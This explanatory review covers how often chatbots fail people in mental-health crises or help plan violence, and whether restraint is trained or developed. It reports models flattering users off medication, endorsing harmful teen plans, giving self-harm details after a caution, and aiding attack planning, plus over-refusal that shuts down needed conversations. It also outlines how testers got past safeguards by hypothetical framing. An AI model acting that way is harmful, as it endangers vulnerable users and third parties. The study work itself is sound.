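# Restraint in language models: how often it fails, and whether it is trained or developed

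## What does it mean for a model to show or lack restraint?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. People use them for schoolwork and programming, and a growing number discuss private troubles with them. Because these models learn from much of the text on the internet, they can also produce text that would help someone hurt themselves or another person, and the companies that release them try to make them withhold it. Researchers have measured how often this fails, but they agree much less about what restraint is. Some treat it as a product of whatever training rewarded, while others think real restraint has to develop in stages, as they believe it does in people.

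A model shows restraint when it withholds or redirects something it is able and under pressure to do, because doing it would probably cause serious harm. Ability matters because a weak model that writes broken malware has failed at the task, not shown restraint. The pressure usually comes from the user's request. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, treats harmful instructions as a conflict between serving the user and preventing harm. Models should obey by default, with exceptions for certain categories of request. Nobody can observe a model's motives, so in practice the "because" in the definition means that the reply should change if the danger is removed and everything else stays the same.

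A refusal, meaning a reply that declines a request, is the most visible sign of restraint but a rather poor measure of it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives two prompts that ask for the same information: the current, battery, wiring and misfire probability needed to ignite a pyrogen (a material common in fireworks) from a distance. The first reads like an engineering specification, and o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse, answered it in full with recommended components. The second opens with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen", and o3 declined in one line. Harm is somewhat more likely when the asker sounds malicious, so the wording matters, but it hardly justifies the whole difference between the two replies.

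The same researchers, who work at OpenAI, propose instead training models for safe completion, which means helping as far as is safe and leaving out the dangerous part. Given the dry version of the prompt, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to fireworks standards and licensed supervision, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals towards replies that give reasons and suggest something safer.

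In many of the hardest conversations, the user wants approval for a harmful plan, and there is no dangerous information for the model to withhold. Restraint then requires limit-setting, which means openly opposing the plan while staying in the conversation. Therapists know this as part of their job. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026), the main difference between a human therapist's kindness and a chatbot's imitation of it is that the therapist's kindness sometimes includes saying no.

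Ending the conversation is safer for the company than for the user. Over-refusal, declining a request that could have been met safely, also harms users. One adolescent interviewed for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* had tried several therapy chatbots that closed the subject whenever self-injury came up, and said, "sometimes I need to talk about it." Those chatbots would get a perfect score on a test that counts every refusal as a success.

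*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor models in hospitals. It lists the decision to answer, block, safely complete or refuse a request as a separate capability, under governance rather than clinical knowledge. A model could therefore know a great deal of medicine and still handle a dangerous request badly.

### A user who has stopped taking prescribed medication

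In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a user who said ChatGPT approved of their decision to come off medication. According to the user, the reply included "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on the case. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes a worse case, in which a user claimed to have stopped several medications and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT again expressed pride. Both reports rely on users' posts, so they show that such replies can happen but not how often they do.

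Suppose someone writes to a model, "I came off my psychiatric medication two weeks ago, I haven't told anyone, I feel free, tell me I did the right thing." The reply may acknowledge the danger, set a limit, do both, or do neither. The replies below are invented.

| | The reply sets a limit | The reply sets no limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger noticed** | "I can't tell you this was right. Stopping suddenly can make people very ill. Could you ring whoever prescribed it today? How have you been sleeping?" | "Stopping suddenly can be risky, but you know your own body, and I'm proud of you." |
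| **Danger missed** | "I'm unable to give medical advice. Please consult a professional." | "What a brave step towards living on your own terms!" |

Only the top-left reply shows restraint in the full sense. The bottom-left reply looks cautious and would pass under many scoring schemes, but it fails the causal test because the model would have given the same reply to a harmless question, such as one about taking a tablet with food. The two replies on the right do the same immediate damage but result from different faults.

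Here, "noticing" means that a model's text mentions the danger. It does not imply that the model experiences anything. "Giving way" means that the text mentions the danger and then endorses the plan anyway.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) found both faults in one small study. Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots and asked each bot to back six bad ideas. One teenager, a depressed girl, wanted to "cross over" and join her AI friends "in eternity". Three bots supported her, and Clark doubted that they had understood this as a euphemism for suicide. Every bot responded at once when a teenager spoke of suicide explicitly, so those three had a limit but failed to recognize that it applied. In other cases, bots recognized the problem and still went along. Several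 voiced concern about a plan but endorsed it when pressed, and one of them explained that it was there to support the user "no matter what". The three bots that approved of a 14-year-old dating a 24-year-old teacher all told him to watch for the power imbalance.

Two of Clark's three teenagers had also stopped their psychiatric medication, and only a few bots suggested that doing so without telling anyone might be a problem.

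Clark's summary figure is 19 endorsements out of 60. A failure rate like this, the share of test cases in which a model did not show the restraint the testers required, combines failures to recognise a danger with failures to hold firm about a recognised one, and the two need different repairs. Making a model firmer in response to the "eternity" case would make it firmer only about dangers it already recognises. Teaching a model more pharmacology will not fix a reply that gives the correct warning and then congratulates the user. It seems reasonable to expect more capable models to miss fewer euphemisms, but there is no comparable reason to expect them to give way less, since a capable model can still agree with a user when it shouldn't.

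An outside observer can't always tell these faults apart. A reply that never mentions the danger might come from a model that missed it, or from one that detected it internally but showed no sign of this in the answer. The reasoning that some models write out before answering helps somewhat. In the excerpts that Yuan and colleagues print, o3's reasoning about the dry pyrogen prompt treats it as a technical calculation, while its reasoning about the blunter prompt identifies an explosive or incendiary device and cites the policy against it. o3 therefore appears to have missed the danger in the first prompt. However, written reasoning is also text generated by the model, and it is an incomplete record of what produced the answer.

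### Where in a model's making restraint can enter

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust it to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an extremely powerful autocomplete and stresses that the model picks up most of its skills and patterns of reasoning at this stage, along with whatever values the text carries. The text comes from countless authors who disagree, and the base model can continue in the voice of any of them, so it has the knowledge that restraint requires but no settled tendency to use it. Given the message about stopping medication, it might continue as a worried doctor or as a cheering stranger on a forum, depending on what kind of text the opening most resembles.

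Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of its April update, describes the usual steps. Developers first fine-tune the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores can reflect correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. Companies also write down the character they are aiming for. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe as having a crucial role in training and a direct effect on how Claude behaves.

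The last layers, the system prompt and guardrails, are added around the model in the finished product. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. The company can change it quickly. OpenAI used one late on a Sunday night to reduce the April update's flattery, then took about a day to return fully to the older model. Guardrails are separate programs. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that examines a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether to intervene. For instance, Meta's Llama Guard is itself a language model that sorts messages into categories of unsafe content. If it flags a message, the product can block the answer or show a stock warning. A user who sees a safe reply cannot tell which layer produced it. Not all the layers are present everywhere the model is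 used, because developers can also build on it through its API, a programming interface that bypasses the company's own app.

### Two views, and what would count against each

On one view restraint is a property of the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. OpenAI's account of the April update comes close to stating it outright: the reward signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour at the end of training. The company believes that several changes, among them a new signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests.)

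If this view is right, changing only the reward or the training data should change the failure rate. Yuan and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, training two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and general post-training but different safety methods. The model trained for safe completion did better on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about as well on openly malicious ones. The view also implies that failures should cluster where the objective doesn't cover a case, as may be true of euphemisms, or where it rewards the opposite of restraint, as it does when users reward approval. Later training should also be able to remove restraint, because only the training pressure that produced it keeps it in place.

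The rival view holds that restraint develops in stages, with later abilities building on earlier ones. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace the application of this idea to machines back to Alan Turing, who in 1950 suggested building a "child machine" and educating it. Aydin and colleagues want to revive the idea for language models. They would order the training text from simple to complex, frame it as the experience of a single "I", and build values in from the first token, so that skills and values become hard to separate. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, makes a closer comparison with children, who learn values at each age at the level they can manage and remain constrained by those values as their abilities grow. Minai considers values added after pretraining superficial. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026)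 recommends a kind of parenting that starts with strong guidance and gradually hands over decisions, with the aim of getting the AI to internalise values.

Other authors think that models are on the wrong side of this line. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models have no equivalent of biological drives and values, and therefore need built-in guardrails. *Dear Dr. Danielle*, an advice column from the American Psychoanalytic Association, describes a chatbot as offering the form of recognition without any capacity for restraint.

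If restraint is a developmental achievement, teaching the same lessons in a different order should give a different result. Restraint should be weak where the earlier capacities it depends on, such as recognising distress, are weak. It should carry over to dangers that no trainer thought of, and it should hold under pressure and when nobody appears to be watching.

Some of these predictions separate the views better than others. Neither Minai nor Aydin and colleagues would deny that rewards change behaviour. They say that today's models get their restraint from post-training and that this is why it breaks so easily, so evidence about current models can support the objective view without bearing on their proposal for future ones. They argue for that proposal but report no experiments that test it. A single failure also does little to decide between the views. Drechsler and Plump point out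 that a statistical objective can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some chance of it, and they say that model raising, too, yields statistically shaped behaviour. Minai grants that even deeply learned values may fail under stress, as they do in people. Better evidence comes from how fast restraint decays under pressure and whether it survives training aimed at something else.

The sharpest test is probably whether the order in which a model learns things affects its restraint. On the strict objective view, only what a model is rewarded for matters, not when it learned it, so an effect of order would count against that view. This would not be enough to establish the developmental view, because training can be sensitive to sequence for ordinary technical reasons. The later ability would also have to depend on the earlier one.

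Both views can be partly true. A model might learn in pretraining to recognise that a girl who talks of eternity means suicide, while reward determines whether it says so or plays along. The two failures in the medication example would then have different origins, with each view describing one of them.

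## How often do chatbots fail people in a mental health crisis?

Published failure rates range from under 1% to 100%, mostly because researchers define failure differently. Some count only replies that support or assist something dangerous, while others also count kind, harmless replies that leave out a crisis line.

Clark used one of the narrower definitions of failure. He pressed each of his ten bots for a clear stance on each teenager's plan and counted a failure only when the bot explicitly supported it, so an evasive answer passed. The bots were therapy apps, role-play characters, general-purpose chatbots told to act as therapists, and two companion bots, Nomi and Replika. Each conversation lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Clark also praised the bots for being supportive, which probably made them more likely to agree.

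His total of 19 endorsements in 60 (32%) doesn't match the two tables in his paper, which both add up to 20. The two companion bots account for the difference, with eight endorsements between them in the table and seven in the text. The extra endorsement would raise the rate only to 33%.

The bots' support varied widely by proposal. None of the ten supported the manic boy's wish to try cocaine, and only one supported taking a knife to school. Three supported dating the teacher, three supported the "eternity" plan and four supported dropping out of school. Nine supported the depressed girl's proposal to stay in her bedroom for a month and not speak to any human being. They called the idea "mature" or "bold", and some offered to draft a letter to persuade her parents. Without that proposal, the rate of support falls to 11 in 50, or 22%.

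Cocaine and knives, unlike staying in a bedroom for a month, presumably appear in every company's safety rules, which would fit the objective view. But the bedroom plan also sounds the mildest of the six, and the girl had said that isolation eased her urges to self-harm, so an untrained human listener might have approved of it too.

### Harmful replies to single messages

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, ran a much larger test on single messages. They drew 2,046 messages from 12 public collections of mental-health text, which included counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. They sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" group, and dropped two that they could not classify. They sent each remaining message three times to each of five models, with no other instructions. Psychologists, practitioners and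 academics with lived experience of mental health problems wrote a protocol for scoring the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini used it to score all 30,660 replies.

The share of replies with the lowest score, 1, was as follows:

| Model | All messages | Messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.26% | 1.2% or less |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
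| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| llama-4-scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The middle column makes every model look safer in a crisis than it is, because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. Self-harm messages made up less than 7% of the test but, judging by the rates, received over 40% of grok-4-fast's harmful replies. For messages about suicidal thoughts, the share of harmful replies was 0.35% for gpt-5-nano, 0.96% for deepseek-v3.2 and 6.40% for grok-4-fast. Results for the smaller categories are much less reliable. Grok-4-fast gave harmful replies to 14% of messages about risk-taking, but there were only 19 such messages.

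The grading is another weak point. Gpt-4o-mini's scores were within one point of the human raters' about 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time. The model was not consistently lenient, but when only a score of 1 counts as harmful, a one-point error can change how a reply is classified. Gpt-4o-mini was also grading its own replies.

Many of grok-4-fast's harmful replies began with a caution, such as advice to contact a professional, and then gave detailed instructions. Llama-4-scout's harmful replies followed the same pattern. Both models detected the danger but still complied in the same answer. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues worry that the opening caution makes such an answer more misleading than one that complies without a warning.

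Developers say that their newer models do better. In an October 2025 blog post quoted in a Northeastern University article, OpenAI wrote, "We've made meaningful progress, but there's more to do." The figures above give this some outside support, since gpt-5-nano, released in August 2025, did less harm than gpt-4o-mini, released in July 2024. Both are small models, and the researchers tested them through the API, so the comparison does not directly measure what ChatGPT's users saw.

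The older model, gpt-4o-mini, typically failed in a different way. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages scored in the middle of the scale, often because it apologized and said it couldn't provide the help the person needed. Such a reply does no direct damage, but it may discourage someone from asking again.

### Harmless replies that leave out help

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, 9 October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* (UA.News) attributed the research to Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI developers, and said it covered 25 models and 718 dialogues. These details match the study in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026).

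Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of all 718 conversations. Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 points that a good reply should meet, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and the clinicians reworded nearly 90% of the drafted points and added many of their own. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote, and they agreed with the clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another. The median model earned 71.4% of the available weight. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, helped by replies more than twice the usual length. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, it dropped to seventh.

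When a model met every checklist point about recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one of the resources or safety steps that the clinicians had specified in 35.3% of conversations. The researchers examined 200 of these failures and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no human help, which amounts to an estimated 2% of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. UA.News therefore overstates the headline result when it reports that chatbots failed to direct people to help in about 35% of test dialogues.

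Most of the 35.3% is incomplete advice, which is a failure of care more than of restraint. The median model did well on the points closest to restraint, meeting 94.5% of those about avoiding harmful suggestions and 98.2% of those about not lecturing or shaming the user. It met only 46.0% of the points about calming the situation and 70.3% of those about resources.

Rein and colleagues also asked 22 of the models about their own omissions. They paired each failed reply with one that met the missed point and asked the model which was the better message to send. In a separate question, they showed it the missed point and asked which reply met it. For omissions that made up 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the point but did not prefer it. For only about 4%, it could not tell the replies apart. Part of the preference was about style, because models chose the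 alternative about three times as often when another model had written it. Even so, ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the omissions. The models seem to have a different standard for what a good reply contains, and when asked about missing resources, they argued in 39% of cases that leaving them out had been right.

Claude Fable 5 sometimes failed by not answering. A filter on the access route that Scale AI used left 7.5% of conversations unanswered, including 34.2% of those about escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The successor, Fable 5.1, scored slightly higher overall because it left fewer conversations unanswered, but it scored slightly lower on the conversations that both versions answered.

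Brewster and colleagues used cruder measures to look for referrals in simulated conversations between troubled teenagers and a range of chatbots. General-purpose models gave no referral to resources such as helplines in about 25% of conversations, and companion bots did worse on all five of the study's measures, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Brewster cautioned that the team had no clinicians' replies to compare with the chatbots' replies.

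The highest failure rate comes from Pichowicz and colleagues (2025), who sent suicidal messages to 24 mental health chatbots and five general-purpose ones. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) report that none of the 29 responded adequately. Scienceline (2026) explains that each chatbot could be rated adequate, marginal or inadequate, depending on whether and how it intervened. All 29 therefore fell short of the top grade, which doesn't mean that all of them did harm.

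### Danger that the user does not name

As in Clark's study, models in larger tests rarely assist a user who states the danger outright. McBain and colleagues, whose work Elbarbary and colleagues review, put 30 questions about suicide, ranked by experts for risk, 100 times each to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three chatbots declined to answer the questions in the highest risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the low, medium and high risk groups in between, and ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions whose answers could make an attempt more lethal. Gemini's odds of answering directly were about a tenth of ChatGPT's, which may reflect better judgement or a general reluctance to discuss suicide.

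The models in that study date from 2024, but the weakness persists in later ones. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found it in all five models they tested. People in distress often ask for facts without saying why, and the models tended to supply them. One message presented a question about self-injury and pain as a matter of physiology. GPT-4o-mini answered with a list of possible explanations and some advice about seeing a doctor for injuries.

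Yet gpt-4o-mini was good at recognising such messages when asked to. On a separate set of 206 messages, its labels agreed with those of four human experts slightly better than the experts' labels agreed with one another. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that models gave neutral or even instructional answers to indirect messages despite being able to label them as signs of a crisis. The labelling prompt told the model to look for a crisis, which an ordinary user's message doesn't do. Still, some replies that seem to have missed the danger must come from models that could have spotted it if prompted to check. Those models would need to use this ability when they answer users.

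Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, found similar failures in tests with teenage users. On every platform it tried, the chatbots overlooked clear signs of a crisis, which its report calls "missed breadcrumbs". They also followed tangents and offered medical explanations for psychiatric emergencies. DHInsights' *AI chatbots fail key safety tests in mental-health study* (2025) reports that a Stanford-led team found models such as GPT-4o unsafe for clinical use, partly because they mishandled suicidal cues. This appears to be the study that Moore and colleagues published in 2025 on whether language models could replace mental health providers.

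*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask about ambiguous remarks, as a good clinician would. It ran 125 configurations of 33 models through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, as well as some cases with no risk. GPT-4o played the patients and also scored the transcripts, matching the clinicians' agreed ratings on 94.2% of items. Scores averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for risk exploration, which means pursuing the information needed to understand an emerging risk. Risk exploration scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Making models reason for longer did not improve scores on average.

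Stronger models seem less likely to miss a crisis entirely. On Rein and colleagues' checklists, Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the points about recognition, while the median model met 82.5% and the best met 93.3%. Incomplete advice after a model recognises a crisis also becomes less common, but even the best model on that measure gave it in 15.9% of recognised conversations, compared with 69.6% for the worst.

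In some studies, chatbots did no better when the danger was more explicit or more severe. Rein and colleagues found that scores averaged 70.7% when the user named a specific method or target and 71.6% when the user was vaguer. In K-Bench, the average overall score for imminent risk was less than half a point below the score for low risk. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation of the Adolescent Mental Health AI* (2026) found that four chatbots covered less of the clinical guidance when teenage personas had severe symptoms than when they had moderate ones.

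These studies, however, score how complete the help is, whereas most of the evidence for the pattern concerns whether a model assists with or endorses something dangerous. A model can reliably refuse to help with an openly stated suicide plan and still give the person incomplete help. Severity also differs from explicitness. Someone with severe depression may say very little about it, and Clark's girl was in grave danger when she talked about eternity.

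### Long conversations and repeated pressure

Clark's conversations lasted no more than half an hour, while researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland talked to chatbots daily over a simulated week, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT's *Защо изкуственият интелект не може да замени психотерапевта*. They wrote three scenarios about people with depression and worsening suicidal thoughts, and tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Replika. On the sixth day, they tried to persuade each chatbot to provide information that, in light of what the user had already said, could make a suicide attempt easier. They succeeded in six of nine tries with ChatGPT, seven with DeepSeek and eight with Replika. Marek Kotas, one of the researchers, said that presenting the question as hypothetical could be enough to get an answer.

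ChatGPT offered crisis support in all nine of that day's conversations, but in six of them it also gave dangerous information. A test that checked only whether ChatGPT mentioned a helpline would have counted all nine as successes.

In a second Wroclaw study, researchers simulated people with psychosis. DeepSeek and Replika sometimes suggested that the user stop taking prescribed antipsychotic medication. The researchers recorded no such suggestion from ChatGPT, whose April 2025 version had reportedly congratulated users on coming off their medication. According to BNT, DeepSeek gave potentially harmful advice in 21% of conversations and Replika in 37%.

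Common Sense Media found that chatbots did fairly well in brief exchanges where a teenager spoke openly about a problem. Their performance fell "dramatically" over long conversations, according to the report as quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. The company mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and used them to test six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

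Rein and colleagues found that models met 74.2% of the weighted points in conversations with a single message and 68.5% in longer ones. The researchers say they cannot attribute the gap to decline over the conversation. Almost all the longer conversations had just three user messages, and they may have been harder cases with more demanding checklists.

They also published 20 much longer transcripts, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to lead Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite astray. Reviewers found violations in 18 of them. The most common was flattering or validating a user in crisis, found in 15. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show whether the failures came early or late.

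Sustained persuasion seems likely to do more damage than the number of messages. K-Bench's conversations ran to 20 turns, and its leading models still scored above 95 on the measure that combines clinical judgement with risk exploration. Vowels and colleagues describe simulated patients who reveal their difficulties gradually, whereas the Wroclaw researchers were trying to get past the safeguards, as were Scale AI's testers in the 40-exchange transcripts. Testing the effect of persuasion would require comparing the same models in conversations of equal length with and without pressure, which none of these studies did.

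Measuring how fast restraint decays would help test between the two views, but it is hard to do. Rein and colleagues tried something similar by asking three clinicians to rate whether each of 492 individual replies was safe and fit to send. The clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, so the researchers withdrew the measure. The same clinicians had agreed reasonably well when they used specific checklists, so the problem may be asking whether a single reply is "safe" without saying what makes it safe.

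### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The main results differ in what they count and in what they divide by.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | Explicit support for a teenager's harmful plan | 19 of 60 proposals (32%) |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | The lowest score, "harmful", for a reply to one message | 0.26% to 2.79% of replies, depending on the model |
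| Rein and colleagues | Any missed resource or safety step after full recognition | 35.3% of recognised conversations |
| Brewster and colleagues, in Science News | No referral by a general-purpose model | About 25% of conversations |
| Pichowicz and colleagues, in Elbarbary and colleagues | Anything short of an adequate crisis response | 29 of 29 chatbots |
| Wroclaw researchers, in BNT | Dangerous information given under pressure on day six | 6 to 8 of 9 attempts, depending on the chatbot |

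The studies' rates can't be meaningfully averaged, because some count proposals and others count replies, conversations or whole chatbots. Converting everything to replies would not solve the problem, because each team chose its own mix of easy and hard cases. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues could have halved their overall rates by adding enough easy messages. The Wroclaw team deliberately tried to get past the safeguards, so its figures show how often a determined user succeeded and don't represent ordinary conversations.

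Even the models' rankings change from test to test. Grok-4-fast was easily the worst of the five models that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested. The Northeastern University article describes a test on sensitive mental health questions in which Grok did as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, while the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all failed 81% of the time. The two tests used different model versions and almost certainly defined failure differently, since models from OpenAI and DeepSeek gave harmful replies around half a percent of the time or less in the first test.

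These tests don't measure how likely a real person in crisis is to get a harmful reply. Estimating that would take a representative sample of actual conversations, which the companies hold. Comparisons within a single test are more useful, because the messages and the scoring stay the same. When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same suicidal messages to every model, gpt-5-nano gave about one harmful reply for every 290 messages, and grok-4-fast gave them about 18 times as often.

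## How often do chatbots help people who say they want to hurt others?

A chatbot that helps a user who talks about attacking a school or a politician endangers people outside the conversation. Three organisations published tests of such requests in 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, and Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, reported failure rates ranging from 1.9% to nearly 100%. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, aimed to describe how people could misuse chatbots and ran only four tests.

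Some attackers have used chatbots. In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three pupils at his school after researching the attack on ChatGPT for almost four months, according to court documents obtained by CNN and described in Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*. CCDH's summary of its findings, reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, mentions a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months earlier over signs of potential violence, but did not alert the police. Cases like these come to light because somebody got hurt, so they don't show how many other people asked for similar help, or how many of them a chatbot refused.

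### The CCDH and CNN test

CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and published the results on 11 March 2026. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and talked to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Their 18 scenarios, nine per country, ranged from school attacks to assassinations and bombings, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*.

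In each four-question conversation, the boy first showed signs of a troubled state of mind, then asked about past violence, and finally asked about targets and weapons. According to MEXC's *Popular chatbots become 'willing accomplices' in violent attacks* (2026), the researchers scored only the replies to the last two questions, one on locations and one on weapons. They ran each combination twice, for a total of 720 scored replies, or 72 per chatbot. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* describes this as a small experiment.

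Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every test, according to CCDH slides posted by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme. Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* gives ChatGPT's rate as 61%. The two exceptions were Claude, which refused in nearly 70% of exchanges, and My AI, which gave no help in 54%, according to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026).

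Each chatbot gave 72 replies, so the order in the middle of the list is uncertain. If every reply were independent, ChatGPT's 61% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, and the real margin is probably wider because the test repeated each scenario. The test can't firmly separate ChatGPT from My AI, although they fall on opposite sides of the 50% line behind the "eight in ten" headline. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, so any real difference may well come from the product rather than the model. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is too large to be due to chance.

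CCDH also counted how often the chatbots discouraged violence, which is close to limit-setting. Claude did so in 76% of cases, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. No other chatbot did so reliably, including My AI, which usually withheld help. Claude seems to have discouraged violence somewhat more often than it refused, so a few of its replies probably objected to the violence without declining the request.

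Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases and also helped with the planning in six of them. No other chatbot explicitly encouraged an attack, although DeepSeek ended one reply about weapons with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" People say that sort of thing to hunters, so DeepSeek may have answered the last question without taking the earlier ones into account. It may also have detected the danger and complied anyway.

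### What the companies' objections do to the headline rate

Google replied that it had since replaced the model the researchers tested, so the rate from late 2025 may no longer describe Gemini. Even if the newer Gemini refused every request, seven of the ten chatbots would still have helped in more than half of their replies.

Newer models aren't always safer. In an earlier CCDH test on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, 53% of GPT-5's replies contained harmful content, compared with 43% for GPT-4. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for safe completion, which may partly explain the result, since a strict reader can find more to object to in a partial answer than in a refusal.

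OpenAI objected that CCDH had counted public addresses and maps together with advice on weapons. CCDH's slides do list both as actionable information, which could have a large effect on the rate because half of the scored questions were about locations. A chatbot that answered all of those and refused every question about weapons would have scored 50%, so the eight chatbots that scored higher must each have given some help with weapons.

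ChatGPT gave help in 61% of its 72 replies, or 44. At most 36 of those were about locations, so at least 8 of its 36 replies to questions about weapons were helpful. Its rate for weapons questions was between 22% and 100%, depending on how the 44 replies were split between the two topics. Accepting OpenAI's objection could therefore lower ChatGPT's rate from 61% to as little as 22%.

Whether a public map should count as help depends on what the test measures. If it measures practical advantage, OpenAI has a good case that the map shouldn't count, because a school's address adds almost nothing to what an attacker could find alone. Its case is weaker if the test measures restraint. In one conversation, ChatGPT showed a map of a high school campus to a user who had expressed interest in school violence, and most adults would have stopped helping at that point. Asking the same questions about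 locations without the earlier messages would show whether the signs of danger changed a chatbot's replies.

### Four covert tests by the US government

GAO ran its tests in response to a request from Senator Maggie Hassan and released its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) dates the testing to May, and the developers did not know about it. Investigators tested four widely used products, Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, once each. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about mass casualties and two to one about economic damage through the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO did not disclose which product gave which results.

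All four products at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. Investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from every product in less than 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four suggested a location and three suggested when to act. GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting plans "largely viable", although they contained errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match any scheduled event.

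It is hard to tell how much of each plan came from a chatbot, because the investigators put the plans together themselves and also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

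GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results don't support comparisons between products. All four tests succeeded, but even if they had been a random sample of attempts by would-be attackers, the true success rate could be as low as 40%. The sample was far from random, since professional investigators spent hours on each product and knew how to look for weaknesses.

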